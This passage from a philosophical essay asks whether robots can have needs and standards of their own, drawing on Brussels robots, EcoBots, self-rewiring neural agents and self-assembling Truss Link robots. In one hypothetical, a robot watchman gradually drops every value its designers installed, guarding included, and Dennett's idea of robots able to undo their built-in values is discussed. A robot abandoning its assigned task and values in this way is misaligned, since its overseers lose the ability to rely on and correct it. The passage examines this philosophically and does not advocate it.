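Engineers could move a robot down the table by giving it a map, without changing what it needs. Moving one across is harder to describe. Suppose the hotel gives the porter a wireless charger that recharges the trolley whenever it catches up with him. Following the lamp now keeps the trolley running, although nobody has changed its program. It would be odd if this alone gave the trolley a standard of its own. The Brussels robot differs because its attraction to the blue light also depends on how much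 charge it has. So for a standard to be the robot's own, the behaviour must keep the robot going, and the robot's need must affect what it does.

A behaviour can be judged by two standards, its goal and its function. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. Their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can check with artificial lamps. Wright thought the function was to maintain their oxygen supply, but Okasha thinks it is probably to avoid predators. In a badly lit tank, plankton could achieve the goal of finding the right light and still be eaten.

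Similarly, a Brussels robot could follow a misplaced blue lamp and run out of power beside it. It would have reached its target but failed to keep itself working. The argument depends on judging the robot by whether it keeps working, though its controller steers only by the light.

Okasha also asks whether goals are objective facts about organisms or something that people project onto them. If people project a robot's goals, they presumably project its standards of success too. There would then be no fact about whether the Brussels robot's standard was its own, and the argument would fail at its first step. Nagel's criteria of plasticity and persistence avoid this problem because observers can test for them, but they do not show whose standard the behaviour serves.

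### The designer chose the needs too

A sceptic can object that the Brussels robot's standard was never its own, because Steels chose its motivations. An owner who types in an address seems to do much the same thing.

One reply is that natural selection chose our standards for us, so if having a designer made a standard somebody else's, a hungry person's need for food would not be their own either. This reply draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that human purposes are real even though they derive from a process of design. In *Postscript, 1994* (1994), he considers it uncontroversial that our bodies are products of a design process that primarily tracks the "interests" of our genes. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (1997), he describes human beings as "a sort of robot", meaning extremely complex, self-controlling and self-sustaining mechanisms designed by natural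 selection.

*A General Theory of Intelligence* describes the goals of people and of NARS, a reasoning program, in a similar way. An *original* goal is imposed on the system from outside, and a *derivative* goal is one the system produces from its original goals. The original goals of NARS are the tasks that people enter, while those of humans and animals are innate drives.

Dennett's point is a good answer to the complaint that somebody designed the robot's needs, but it also weakens the contrast between needs and tasks. If a designer can give a robot a need for energy that is truly its own, it is unclear why an owner can't do the same with a task. On the NARS scheme, both would be original goals. A defender of the argument has to find another difference between them, and the obvious candidate is that only an unmet need stops the robot.

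One could also deny that natural selection is a designer in the relevant sense, because it has no plan. Hakli and Mäkelä, who count a robot's engineered history against its autonomy, might accept this distinction.

Selective breeding is an awkward case for this view. Shepherds deliberately bred dogs to be keen to gather sheep, shaping the dogs' motivation for human purposes. But the urge still seems to be the dog's own, much as the urge to hunt is a wolf's. Dogs differ from robots in many other ways, but the example suggests that deliberate design does not by itself make a motivation somebody else's.

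### Values that a robot could give up

Perhaps a standard becomes an agent's own when the agent can revise it. In his 2008 book, McFarland considered this possibility for the accountable robot, which needs its own values as well as its designers'. The robot can learn to adjust its values, but McFarland thought this learning had to depend on some initial values that the robot could not change.

Dennett thought McFarland had overlooked the possibility that engineers could build a robot eventually able to undo even the initial values they had installed, although building one might be unwise. He suggested that only a robot with this dangerous ability might deserve punishment for its misdeeds or rewards for its heroism.

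McFarland and Dennett may both be partly right. Suppose a robot night watchman starts out valuing three things: guarding the building, staying charged and not frightening innocent people. It learns that its patrols frighten many cleaners and use a lot of charge, so it stops guarding to serve its other two values better, and helps lost visitors instead. Later it finds that it can help more visitors and frighten fewer people if it occasionally lets its battery run flat, so it stops valuing its charge. Finally, it learns to shout at visitors who are about to walk into danger, and it stops caring about frightening people because helping them now matters more.

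At each step the robot relied on values it was not revising, as McFarland's argument requires, but in the end none of the original three remained. McFarland could reply that the robot's procedure for revising its values stayed the same. The robot would then have to be able to revise that procedure too, perhaps also one part at a time.

This does little to support the claim that motivational autonomy is a higher grade of purpose. If owning a standard requires being able to give it up, a robot programmed always to put survival first does not own its standard. A parcel robot that could reconsider whether to deliver parcels would come closer to owning its standard. People seem to have some of this freedom, since many decide not to have children even though natural selection shaped them to reproduce.

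### Adding more needs

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) holds that the richer the set of goals an agent can pursue, the more autonomous it is. A car that can also overtake and deal with intersections is far more autonomous than one that can only keep to its lane. By this measure, a robot with five needs is more autonomous than a robot with one, but having five needs instead of five tasks does not make it more autonomous.

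The same paper distinguishes transient goals, which an agent can set aside once it has achieved them, from invariant goals, which it has to satisfy continuously. Reaching a destination is a transient goal for a car, while staying safe and staying charged are invariant goals. Invariance alone doesn't explain why staying charged feels more like the robot's own goal, because a manufacturer can require a car to be safe at all times without making safety something the car needs.

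Adding a second need makes an important difference to a robot with nothing else to do, because with only one need it has no priorities for an outsider to control. Further needs mostly add complexity. With *n* needs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs can conflict, which is one pair for two needs and fifteen for six. A robot with six needs may therefore be much harder to predict, and so harder to control.

But the number of conflicts a robot has to settle does not determine whose standard it works to. An irrigation controller with six fields also has fifteen possible conflicts to settle, but the dryness of the fields matters only to the farmer.

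Complexity could still change a robot's purposes indirectly. A robot that has many needs and must travel far between the places where it can meet them may do badly unless it anticipates its future condition. Its designers might then give it explicit goals and a planner. That would move the robot down a row in the table, but its standard of success would still come from the same source.

### One ladder or two scales

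The strongest case for placing motivational autonomy on a single scale of purpose is that guidance and standard are not really separate. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama base goals on the self-maintenance of autonomous systems. They think an agent's goals form a network of means and ends that connects its overall self-maintenance with its most basic links between sensing and moving. Their minimal requirements for genuine teleological behaviour include initiating an action in relation to a goal and adapting the action when something disturbs it.

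On a view like this, an adjustment counts as a correction only because the agent has something to maintain. If a parcel planner misreads house number 14 as 41, the customer will regard this as an error, but the planner's own upkeep doesn't depend on reading the number correctly. An animal that mistakes a poisonous berry for an edible one has made an error by its own standard. The lowest grade of purpose would be maintaining oneself, followed by balancing several needs and then forming explicit goals that serve those needs. Animals probably developed these abilities in roughly that order. A parcel planner would have something that resembles the highest grade without the lower ones.

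This is a serious argument, but it supports a different conclusion from the original one. If the planner's address is not really a goal, then the planner has no purpose at all, rather than a lower grade of purpose than a robot with needs. The Brussels robot might have no purpose either, because it maintains itself only by keeping its battery charged.

The order in which abilities evolved does not show that later ones depend on earlier ones. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly, but aeroplanes fly without feathers. Likewise, planning may have evolved to help animals meet their needs, but it could still work in a machine that has no needs.

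The first argument for two scales is that engineers can build all four kinds of robot in the table. Boden also separates the two matters, since her first dimension of autonomy concerns the influence of inner mechanisms and her second concerns their origin. The mechanisms may or may not include explicit representations of future states. She considers the controversy over whether animals have such representations irrelevant to the first dimension.

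Even *A Matter of Time*, which bases goals on self-maintenance, warns against conflating goal-directedness with autonomy. It allows that a system may maintain itself while mostly restoring its previous state after a disturbance.

*Teleology*, a Duke University web page, addresses how a bacterium finds its food, how a homing torpedo stays on course and how our wants guide our behaviour. Natural selection explains why the bacterium has a mechanism for finding food, but does not steer the bacterium while it swims. The torpedo's designer does not steer the torpedo either. One can therefore explain how each stays on course without first deciding whose purposes it serves.

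A comparison also counts against the premise that a standard of one's own makes behaviour more fully purposive. Shivering helps keep a cold person alive, so its standard is the person's own continued functioning. A courier who plans a route across the city to deliver a stranger's parcel works to somebody else's standard. But planning the delivery seems much more purposive than shivering.

A defender could reply that the courier has adopted the task, perhaps to earn a living or just to be helpful. This is plausible, but then the grade of purpose depends on whether an agent can make a standard its own, not on whether the standard began as a need. The Brussels robots could not adopt a standard, and neither can a simple parcel planner.

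I find the case for two scales more convincing. The two may well go together in animals, since an animal that can plan will mostly plan to meet its needs, but designers can separate them. If both scales count, the robot that plans its own recharging ranks highest and the luggage trolley lowest. The Brussels robot has the better claim to a standard of its own, but the parcel planner has more sophisticated guidance, so ranking those two requires deciding how much each scale counts.

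At most, acting on one's own needs is a higher grade of purpose when guidance is equal. That would rank the Brussels robot above the trolley and the robot that plans its recharging above the parcel planner. Even this assumes that having one's own standard is better, rather than just different. A diary serves its writer's own purposes, but that doesn't make it more fully a piece of writing than a commissioned biography. The best reason to rank the robot with needs higher would be that it has something to lose if it fails.

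## Whether a robot has anything at stake in surviving

When a Brussels robot runs out of charge away from the station, it crosses its lethal boundary and stops. If somebody carries it to the charger an hour or a month later, it works as before. An animal that has starved past its own lethal boundary usually can't be revived by feeding, because its cells need a constant supply of energy to repair their membranes and replace worn-out proteins. If that supply fails for long enough, the structures that could have used new food break down.

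If a robot loses nothing lasting when its battery runs flat, staying charged may not be the robot's own goal. Its charge may matter only to the people who want it to run.

But the ability to restart does not cleanly separate robots from animals. Tardigrades, microscopic animals that often live in moss, can dry out until their metabolism nearly stops, then revive years later when they get wet. A Mars rover uses some of its charge to heat its electronics, and if its battery stays flat through a Martian winter, the cold can permanently ruin them. The theorists who deny that robots have needs of their own rely on another difference, which is that a tardigrade, unlike a rover, produced its own body.

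### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

In 2007, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo reviewed how artificial life researchers used the word "autonomy" and sorted the uses into two classes. A system has *behavioural autonomy* if it deals with its surroundings in a stable or flexible way, for example by working without constant supervision or coping with disturbances. It doesn't matter who decided what the system is. A system has *constitutive autonomy* only if it produces and maintains itself. McFarland's motivational autonomy belongs in the behavioural class, since it doesn't depend on where an agent came from.

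The model for constitutive autonomy is the living cell. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called its organisation *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-production". A cell's enzymes make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart, so they can go on working. These processes keep rebuilding one another, and the cell thereby produces its own boundary. A robot doesn't make its own parts, and its designers decide where it ends. They exclude the charger, for example, although the robot can't run without one.

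Varela later widened the idea so that a system could be autonomous without physically making its parts, as long as its processes depended on one another and together formed a recognisable unit. Social systems, for example, could then count as autonomous even though they have no metabolism.

### The case against the robot's needs

In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe argued that a machine is "by constitution non-autonomous" if its existence as a unit has nothing to do with its operation.

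Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, develop this objection using the philosopher Hans Jonas's comparison of organisms with target-seeking torpedoes. Jonas observed that a feedback mechanism exists whether or not it is running, whereas an organism has to keep going to exist at all. Froese and Ziemke call the machine's way of existing "being by being" and the organism's "being by doing". An organism has reason for concern because its efforts to keep itself going may fail at any moment, while a robot that goes on existing whatever it does has no such reason.

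They apply this to a robot that Domenico Parisi described, which has one input for hunger and another for thirst. The inputs help produce the robot's behaviour, but Froese and Ziemke think it is at best a metaphor to say that the robot wants to drink. Only an observer gives the inputs that meaning. The same would be true of *EnergyDebt* in the Brussels robots. A low battery would count as a need only to someone who expected the robot to keep running.

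*How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) gives checkable conditions for autonomy. A system is *operationally closed* if each of its processes depends on at least one of the others, though they may also depend on outside conditions. It is *precarious* if each process would run down without the others. An autonomous system consists of processes that actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious circumstances.

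Read literally, these conditions come close to fitting a Brussels robot. The robot must charge its battery to drive, and it must drive to dim the lamps and reach the charging station, so each activity would soon stop without the other. Together they sustain the robot's basic cycle of working and recharging, but the chassis, motors and program remain if that cycle breaks down. Di Paolo and Iizuka require a system to help define its own organisation, so they would presumably also object that Steels set the cycle up from outside. But they allow for autonomy above the level of metabolism, for example in social interaction, so they could not dismiss the cycle just because it produces no physical parts.

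The philosopher Pim Haselager came to a related view while trying to reconcile two uses of "autonomy". Roboticists use the word to mean working independently, while philosophers use it to mean choosing one's own goals. He suggested that both groups discuss what makes a goal one's own. His answer was having a body that continually works to keep itself stable.

This seems to require less than autopoiesis, since a body can keep itself stable without producing its parts. A hovering drone has to keep adjusting its rotors or it will fall and break, whereas RaccoonBot needs no power to stay on its wire because its worm gear locks. By Haselager's criterion, taken at face value, the drone's goal of staying level is more its own than RaccoonBot's goal of finding sunlight. Few people would conclude that the drone cares more about its future, so the criterion probably needs a richer notion of bodily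 stability, closer to the way an animal regulates its temperature, blood and tissues together. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* notes that few researchers have given robots any bodily need besides energy, such as keeping an engine intact or at the right temperature.

### Degrees of self-maintenance

Mark Bickhard, who works in philosophy and psychology, considers a system autonomous if it actively contributes to its own persistence. These contributions can differ in kind and degree. His standard simple example is a candle flame, which melts and vaporises the wax it burns and draws in fresh air. The flame can't do anything different when the wax runs out. A bacterium can do more, because it keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a new direction.

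On Bickhard's scale, a Brussels robot resembles the bacterium because both change their behaviour to suit their circumstances. But the robot contributes only to its own charge, while the bacterium also maintains its membrane, its enzymes and the filaments it swims with. The robot has some autonomy on this scale, but so does a candle flame, and hardly anyone thinks a flame has something to lose. Contributing to its own persistence is therefore not enough to give a robot a stake in surviving.

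Varela thought there could be nothing between autopoietic systems and all other systems. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo prefer a continuum with a behavioural and a constitutive dimension, in line with Boden's view that autonomy has several dimensions. They mention two further ways to grade the constitutive dimension. Barandiaran and Moreno would grade a system by how many of the constraints on its activity it generates itself. The other way is a scale that runs from negative feedback through homeostasis to autopoiesis. Nobody could measure a robot with either yet, and Froese and his co-authors acknowledge that the steps of the scale need more precise definitions.

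The strict criterion excludes all present robots because of how engineers build them, although a common complaint is that it excludes every robot by definition. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo regard the exclusion of present robots as a drawback, but they also find the behavioural criteria so loose that many machines meet them trivially. Varela thought that people could in principle make autopoietic systems at will. Di Paolo and Iizuka also see no contradiction in artificial autonomy, if designers supply suitable materials and conditions and let the system form itself.

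The step from self-production to concern is more doubtful. Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that concern does not follow logically from self-production, and that the step does not explain why there is anything it is like to be an organism. They ask readers to judge the idea by how coherent a theory it yields. Suppose surgeons gradually replaced all of a woman's tissues with durable parts that worked just as well and never needed repair. Like Jonas's machine, she would then exist whether she was active or not. It seems conceivable that she would still dread being switched off for good. If so, a being can care about survival without producing itself, even if every being that now cares about it does produce itself.

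### Robots that digest their food

Engineers in Bristol have come closer to metabolism with the EcoBots, which run on food. *Artificial symbiosis*, by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, describes EcoBot-II, a 780-gram robot that carries microbial fuel cells. In each cell, bacteria from sewage sludge break down food in a closed chamber, and an electrode collects some of the electrons this releases. The electrons flow through a circuit to a second electrode, which is exposed to the air, and combine there with oxygen and protons to form water.

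The experimenters first ran the fuel cells down so that leftover nutrients would not power the robot. They then put one dead fly in each cell. The cells produced too little electricity for continuous movement, so EcoBot-II stored it and acted in bursts. About every 14 minutes it moved two or three centimetres towards a light and transmitted a temperature reading. It took six hours to cover 50 centimetres. In longer runs it lasted an average of 11 days on a single feeding and travelled two metres, at less than a tenth of its speed in the short runs. People had to feed it and moisten its electrodes by hand.

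EcoBot-III did more for itself than the earlier EcoBots. According to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, it had 48 fuel cells in two tiers. It collected food and water, digested the food and got rid of the waste, which would otherwise have poisoned the bacteria. *EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) reports that it ran for seven days on sludge before a mechanical failure required human help. It extracted only about 1% of the energy in its food. The review *Microbial fuel cells* nevertheless calls it the first self-sustainable robot of its kind, because people had to feed and maintain the earlier ones.

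A starved EcoBot is harder to revive than a robot with a flat battery, because if its bacteria die, somebody has to introduce a new culture. Ieropoulos and his colleagues call the arrangement a symbiosis, since the robot feeds the bacteria and they supply it with energy.

But the bacteria are the only part of the robot that metabolises, and their food does not rebuild its motors, pumps or frame. *Research Trends and Future Perspectives in Marine Biomimicking Robotics* argues that such designs are far from equivalent to metabolism because the process does not extend throughout the robot's structure. A cart stops if its horse starves, which gives the owner a reason to feed the horse, but the cart itself does not go hungry. The long-term goal of a later project, described in *Microbial Fuel Cell Based Thermosensor for Robotic Applications*, is a robot between a mouse and a rat in size. Its sensing,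 processing and movement would count as living in a loose sense, as would its power supply. Even such a robot would need to use its food for repair before one could compare it with an animal.

### Agents that rewire themselves

In 2000, Ezequiel Di Paolo used simulated evolution, without modelling metabolism, to produce light-seeking robots controlled by small neural networks. Selection favoured robots that both reached the light and kept the activity of their simulated neurons within set limits. Whenever a neuron's activity went outside its limits, its connections kept changing until the activity was back within them.

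Di Paolo then inverted the robots' vision, as if he had swapped the left eye with the right. Robots that had steered towards the light now steered away from it. In some robots this also destabilised the neurons' activity, so the connections changed until the activity settled down, and by then the robot was approaching the light again. These robots had never experienced inverted vision during their evolution, but they recovered because selection had tied their internal stability to success in reaching the light.

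Iizuka and Di Paolo extended the design to two kinds of light. Each neuron had one stable range for approaching light A and another for approaching light B. While its neurons remained in one set of ranges, the robot would keep approaching the same light. A disturbance could push them out of those ranges and lead the robot to switch to the other light. The robot could therefore have a lasting but changeable preference without any component that stored it.

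Di Paolo and Iizuka contrast this with an agent they built as a warning. It could catch falling circles and avoid diamonds, or the reverse, depending on an external signal. They then let a small oscillating circuit supply the signal, so that the agent appeared to choose its own goals. They regard this as a sham, since the circuit could direct the agent by remote control from another room. The motivations in Steels's robots would fail the same test, because a computer outside the arena could calculate *EnergyDebt* and send it by radio. But the test seems too strict. If a computer in another room controlled a patient's insulin pump, the pump would still serve the patient's own need for insulin.

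The self-rewiring robots also fall short of autonomy in the strong sense, and Di Paolo and Iizuka present them only as models of certain aspects of it. In *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, Froese and Di Paolo (2008) explain that the experimenter still has to define what counts as an agent for the evolutionary process. They also discuss the objection that engineers start from inert parts, whereas living things consist of chemicals that are active from the outset. They reply that this rules out an artificial metabolism made of such parts, but perhaps not a self-maintaining pattern of neural activity.

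In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) also object that the limits on the neurons in Di Paolo's robots were arbitrary values labelled "homeostatic", and that the robots could function without staying within them. They wanted a system that had to bear the consequences of its own mistakes, or in their phrase had "skin in the game".

They built a neural network that classifies images of handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 can lower the network's learning rate, which is how much each example changes it, and digits from 5 to 9 can raise it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network either "ingests" or rejects the digit it has just classified. To decide, it tests two copies of itself on recent images, one at the learning rate it predicts from ingesting the digit and one at its current rate, and keeps the rate that gives better accuracy. If it mistakes a 9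 for a 0, it will predict that ingesting the digit would lower its learning rate, when it would actually raise it.

The experimenters then repeatedly swapped labels, so that images of zeros, for example, counted as nines. With few or no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the vulnerable network. At the highest rate of swapping, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network continued to improve. A third network, whose learning rate changed at random, did badly.

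These results don't show that vulnerability caused the improvement. A network that periodically tried a higher or lower learning rate and kept the better one might have done just as well without ingesting any digits. Man and colleagues did not run this comparison. The damage is also reversible, since anyone could reset a bad learning rate to its starting value of 0.005, much as one recharges a battery.

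### Growing from the parts of other robots

A robot that physically builds and repairs itself might seem to answer the objection about bodies. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in July 2025) sets two conditions for a robot to have a metabolism. The robot must grow without physical help from anything except robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and robots or their parts.

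The robots consist of identical bars called Truss Links. Each weighs 280 grams, extends from 28 to 43 centimetres and has a magnet at either end. A single link can only crawl back and forth. In the main demonstration, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it 66.5% faster downhill.

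The robots could also recover from some kinds of damage. When they fell off a 30-centimetre ledge and came apart, they sometimes reassembled, though in several attempts the links rolled away. A link is programmed to contract and let go when its battery is nearly empty, which Wyder and colleagues compare to the programmed death of cells. In one experiment, a tetrahedron attached to a fresh link, shed its "dead" walking stick and put the new link in its place.

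In every physical experiment, however, a person controlled the links from a keyboard, sometimes by starting pre-programmed movements. Folding the first tetrahedron took 37 attempts, during which the experimenters adjusted the surroundings and the operator learned how to do it. In 2,000 simulated 20-minute runs with random movements, no tetrahedron formed. Wyder and colleagues infer that one would eventually form by chance. They may be right, but a robot that has to wait for that has little control over its own growth.

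The links also come ready-made, each with its own motors and batteries and over $200 worth of materials. An animal breaks down food and makes its own tissues from it, but these robots only attach finished modules. They still go beyond the Brussels robots on the constitutive side, because a robot's present body can result partly from what it has done. They do much worse on the behavioural side, since nothing in a Truss Link robot's condition made it look for a new part, whereas a Brussels robot looked for its charger because its battery was low.

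In announcing the work, Columbia Engineering said that people will not be able to maintain all the robots they come to depend on, so the robots must learn to look after themselves. This explains why people would want such machines, but leaves open whether the machines would have a reason of their own to repair themselves.

### Parts that care

According to the talk abstract *Desire homuncularism*, Dennett changed his view late in his career and came to suspect that a real mind needs parts that themselves have simpler forms of caring and agency. He drew on Terrence Deacon, who traces purpose back to processes that use up the conditions they depend on and would soon stop. Two such processes can sometimes slow each other down so that both last longer. Deacon thinks more elaborate purposes arose from beginnings like these.

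The abstract offers two arguments for the view that complex desires must consist of simpler ones. The first compares a corporation with a volunteer club. A corporation still pursues profit after replacing an employee, but a club's goals come from what its members want, so they shift when the membership changes. A genuine mind is supposed to resemble the club. The second argument is that such goals are harder to fake. Someone could satisfy a corporation's profit motive by altering numbers in a spreadsheet, but deceiving the club would mean deceiving each member.

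By these standards AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, has nothing at stake, and the same may be true of large language models. Keith Frankish, quoted in the abstract, describes these models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a great deal but want nothing. The standards do not rule out non-biological minds, because they require a certain organisation rather than a particular material.

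EcoBot-III is relevant to this theory because the bacteria that power it are alive. If bacteria have even the simplest form of caring, the robot has parts that care. But replacing them with another culture would change the robot's power supply and not its behaviour towards food, so that behaviour does not depend on what the bacteria care about.

However, the comparison with a club has a weakness. The human body replaces the lining of the gut every few days without changing the person's desires. The new cells resemble the old ones, but the same could be said of a corporation's employees. The argument about faking is more convincing. If somebody rigged a Brussels robot's battery sensor to read "full", the robot would ignore the charger until it stopped. A person who fills her stomach with water soon gets hungry anyway, because her body registers a shortage of food in several ways.

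### What would have to change, and how to test it

If self-production is what gives an agent a stake in its survival, each of these machines lacks something different.

| Machine | What depends on its activity | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels robot | Its charge | A body that decays unless the robot maintains it |
| EcoBot-III | Its charge and the life of its bacteria | The ability to rebuild its own parts from food |
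| Di Paolo's robots | The stability of a simulated network | Limits that it cannot cross without ceasing to exist, and an identity that no experimenter defines |
| Digit classifier | Its learning rate | The possibility of a loss that nobody can reset |
| Truss Link robot | Its shape | Parts of its own making, and growth that responds to its own condition |

Experimenters could test for most of this. They could stop a machine's activity for a month and see what had decayed. They could damage it in a way its designers had not foreseen, as Di Paolo did by inverting his robots' vision, and see whether it repaired the damage or only restored some quantity that usually went with being intact. They could falsify one of its internal signals and see whether other signals compensated.

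A machine that passed such tests would have a body that depended on its own efforts, and it would protect that body in many ways. Whether its survival mattered to it would depend on which theory was right. Froese and Ziemke would look for self-production, and *Desire homuncularism* would look for parts that care. A machine could have one without the other. Experiments could settle the dispute only if there were an independent sign of caring to test the theories against. A machine's behaviour might provide one, but the two sides interpret that behaviour differently. The same difficulty arises with bacteria, which produce themselves, repair some kinds of damage and die for good if they fail. Biologists and philosophers still disagree about whether anything matters to them.
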